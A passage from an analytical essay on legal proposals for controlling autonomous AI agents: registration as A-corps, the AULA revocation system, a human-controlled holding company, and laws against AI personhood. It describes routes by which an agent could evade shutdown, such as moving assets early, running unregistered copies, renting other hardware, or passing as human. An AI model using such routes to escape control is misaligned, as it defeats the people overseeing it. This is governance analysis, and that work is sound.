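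The reply about visibility is stronger than the reply about profit. It works while the assets are in a bank or somewhere else officials can reach, but an agent that planned its turn could move them first. The reply about profit depends on the agent's goals, and an agent that expected to win might not care about losing future trade.

#### Why Arbel and colleagues want a mandate

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to adopt A-corps voluntarily, because suppliers and lenders would prefer an agent with assets and a known owner. They still think the law should eventually require registration, for four reasons:

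- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to check its certificate.
- A dishonest agent can present a false certificate.
- Some customers want secrecy too, such as money launderers and buyers of illegal goods.
- Other customers would rather not look, because checks cost money and might lose them business.

The mandate would require agents to hold a valid registration before taking economically significant actions, and would require the businesses they deal with to check it. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and anyone who used a false certificate could face criminal penalties. A lighter version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

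Businesses would see that an A-corp's certificate was valid, but they wouldn't necessarily learn who owned it. Investigators could obtain the owner's identity when they needed it.

### Revoking an agent's authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would attach the means of stopping an agent to its permissions. An independent registry would record each agent and the person or company responsible for it. Contracts written partly in code would set out what the agent may do. Before each important act, a checking program called a legal interlock would compare the act with those contracts, then either allow it, block it or send it to a named person for a decision.

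A revocation would work as follows:

1. Something triggers it, such as a breach of contract, an instruction from the responsible person, a ruling by an authority with power over the agent, or an unregistered copy.
2. The system that manages the agent's permissions sends the revocation to its legal interlock, which blocks further acts.
3. Every credential derived from the agent's own becomes invalid, so its sub-agents lose their authority without separate orders.
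4. The legal interlocks of other firms receive the revocation and refuse to deal with the agent.
5. The system records when the agent's legal authority ended and when its activity actually stopped.

The two recorded times matter because a company can remain bound by an agent's acts after withdrawing the agent's authority. In *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), an English court held a man liable to a trader who had no notice that the man's insanity had ended his agent's authority.

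Suppose an AI agent's authority to act is revoked at 10:00 but it keeps working until 14:00. A supplier that sold it something at 11:00 without knowing about the revocation might still be able to claim payment from the owner. If the supplier's system had received the revocation at 10:01, that claim would be much weaker. Records of these times would also let the body that ordered the revocation see how long its order took to stop the agent, which no existing dissolution procedure measures.

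A firm that had lost contact with the system could accept a revoked credential until it expired. If credentials lasted 24 hours, a revoked agent might have almost a day to use one. Shorter lifetimes would shorten this period, but a network fault would then stop more agents that had not been revoked.

Blycha and colleagues would also allow a partial stop when a full one would cause serious losses. For example, a hospital's ordering agent could lose the power to sign new contracts but keep ordering medicine. This would address much of Lemley and Casey's concern about the people who depend on a system, if someone had written suitable limits in advance.

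Cancelling permissions does not by itself turn off a computer. Blycha and colleagues suggest connecting revocation to security tools such as NVIDIA's, which confine an agent to an isolated part of a machine. NVIDIA says its hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave. Connecting revocation to these tools would help only if the agent runs on equipment that has them, and an owner who wanted to avoid a shutdown could rent other equipment.

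AULA's biggest weakness is that it can't stop copies made outside the system, because they have no credential to revoke. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA can't prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto other hardware, but they answer that every participating firm would refuse to deal with the copy, so its sources of money and computing would shrink as more firms joined. They therefore want a rule that only registered agents may be used, adopted before unregistered agents become widespread.

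The answer is plausible, but no results yet show how large the effect would be. AULA is still a design and does not specify in detail how an agent would prove its authority to another firm. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing as an open question.

Other registration proposals would do more for victims after a failure. Blycha and colleagues discuss Kevin Werbach's proposal that a fully registered agent come with a bond, money set aside in advance that could pay victims even if the agent and its owner had disappeared.

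### A human-controlled holding company

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a structure with two companies. An AI system would run the day-to-day business of an operating company, which could own assets and sign contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company, serve as its director and have the power to veto its decisions or shut it down.

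Brensing lists events that would lead to immediate suspension and others that would lead to an investigation first:

| Immediate suspension | Investigation first |
|---|---|
| A crime or a violation of human rights | Too little revenue to meet the company's obligations |
| Repeated, unexplained departures from the company's stated purpose | Loss of company registration or regulatory approval |
| A security breach that exposes people's data or endangers the finances | Several well-supported complaints of harm |
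| A prohibited activity, such as weapons development | A change in the law that makes the structure unlawful |

In a suspension, the holding company would take direct control of the operating company. If it then dissolved that company, it would have to disclose the company's activities and finances, publish its reasons and use the remaining assets for the company's stated purposes. Company law would still require it to pay creditors first.

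The structure needs no new law, because some European countries already let one company serve as another's director. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus. Meow similarly advises putting each agent in an LLC under the operator's own company, but Brensing adds quarterly public reports, yearly audits and written triggers.

Critics could object that the second company would protect the people behind the business from liability. Brensing replies that victims would have an obvious company to sue, and that courts can hold owners liable if they use a company to evade their legal duties. This is a fair answer about whom victims would sue first, but it is less reassuring about payment, because persuading a court to hold the owners liable despite the two companies could take years.

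The bigger problem is that termination depends entirely on the human at the top. Even an "automatic" trigger works only if someone notices a crime and someone with the passwords takes over. If the human at the top died or stopped paying attention, the holding company would be in much the same position as Larkspur's missing owner. The pilot could reduce this risk by naming a second person, giving them tested shutdown credentials and allowing an outside auditor to use the trigger.

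Brensing also wants arbitrary shutdowns to have legal and reputational consequences. The aim is cooperation between humans and AI systems. Half of the operating company's net profit would fund research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of AI entities. Protection against careless owners may be useful, but an owner who feared a dispute might wait too long to stop a dangerous agent.

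### Laws against AI personhood

Some legislatures have tried to keep AI systems from gaining any legal status of their own. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

These laws don't apply to an agent that acts through an LLC with a human member, because the LLC is the legal person and the agent needs no legal status of its own. Utah itself lets organisations governed by blockchain programs register as legal entities.

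A ban on AI managers would come closer. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill could invalidate an operating agreement that named an agent as manager. But the human member could become manager in name and approve whatever the agent proposed, and prosecutors would have to prove that the human's role was a sham. LoPucki avoided Delaware's rule on human directors more simply, by forming a corporation without a board.

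Winning a case under a management ban would not shut down the agent. It might leave the company with no lawful manager, which could delay a bank or cloud firm that needed instructions from someone with authority. The ban would be more useful if violating it were grounds for dissolving the company and appointing a receiver, because an operating agreement that names software as manager is easier to prove than fraud.

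Laws against personhood are better justified as a way to protect human responsibility. In 2017, the European Parliament considered a special status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. According to Brensing, the idea failed partly because critics, including Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, feared that manufacturers would use the status to avoid liability. Brensing argues that refusing any legal status leaves nobody properly responsible once humans no longer control a system's decisions. But victims can already sue an ordinary company, so Brensing's argument supports regulating AI-run companies more strongly than it supports making software a person.

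Laws that rule out AI personhood could also prevent a future obstacle to shutdown. Lemley and Casey suggest that legislatures might one day give some robots legal rights, perhaps including a right not to be shut down without a fair procedure. In a state with such a law, only the owner and other affected people would have those rights.

### How the proposals handle three kinds of agent

The table is based on the assumption that registration is voluntary under the A-corp and AULA proposals. An agent not registered under either proposal acts through an ordinary company or without a company.

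| Proposal | Cooperative owner | Absent owner | Agent outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | The owner winds up the company and stops the agent | The state could withdraw the certificate, but the software may keep running | Firms that choose to check certificates may refuse it |
| AULA | The owner revokes the agent's authority and that of its sub-agents | A preset trigger or an official ruling can do the same | Participating firms refuse it, while others may accept it |
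| Two-tier structure | The holding company takes control or dissolves the operating company | The trigger occurs, but perhaps nobody acts on it | No effect |
| Law against AI personhood or management | The owner remains responsible and can already stop the agent | A ban on AI managers could support a court case | The law applies, but provides no way to turn the agent off |

If the owner cooperates, the A-corp and the two-tier structure add little, since an owner with the right passwords can already shut the agent down. AULA adds more because it would also stop sub-agents that the owner had forgotten or never knew about. Delaware's proposed AIC would similarly help by requiring owners to plan a shutdown in advance.

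In theory, AULA also handles an absent owner best, because revocation doesn't require the owner's help. A contract could require Larkspur's owner to confirm every 30 days that they were still supervising the agent. If the owner missed the deadline, the agent's credentials would expire. A bank or cloud firm could add the same condition to its terms without waiting for a national registry.

Voluntary schemes do least about agents outside them because they tend to attract people with little to hide. A careful business might register in return for easier contracts or limited liability. As with the AIC trial, someone planning a fraud could instead use an ordinary LLC, without publishing the owner's name or giving officials a way to cancel the agent's credentials.

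A mandate would help by putting duties on banks, cloud firms and large customers, which officials can find more easily than an agent. Britain's VAT rule for online marketplaces works this way. But an agent needs only one hosting firm that doesn't check. If a fraud like Larkspur's billed ten customers $2,000 a month each, and nine refused to pay an unregistered agent, the remaining payment would still cover its $2,000 in monthly server costs.

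An agent could also avoid the mandate by pretending to be human. Arbel and colleagues would not require people to present certificates when they act for themselves, so an agent that passed as a person would not have to show one. Blycha and colleagues suggest that businesses separate agents from people with checks such as live identity tests. Those checks would take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and an agent could still pay a human accomplice to pass them.
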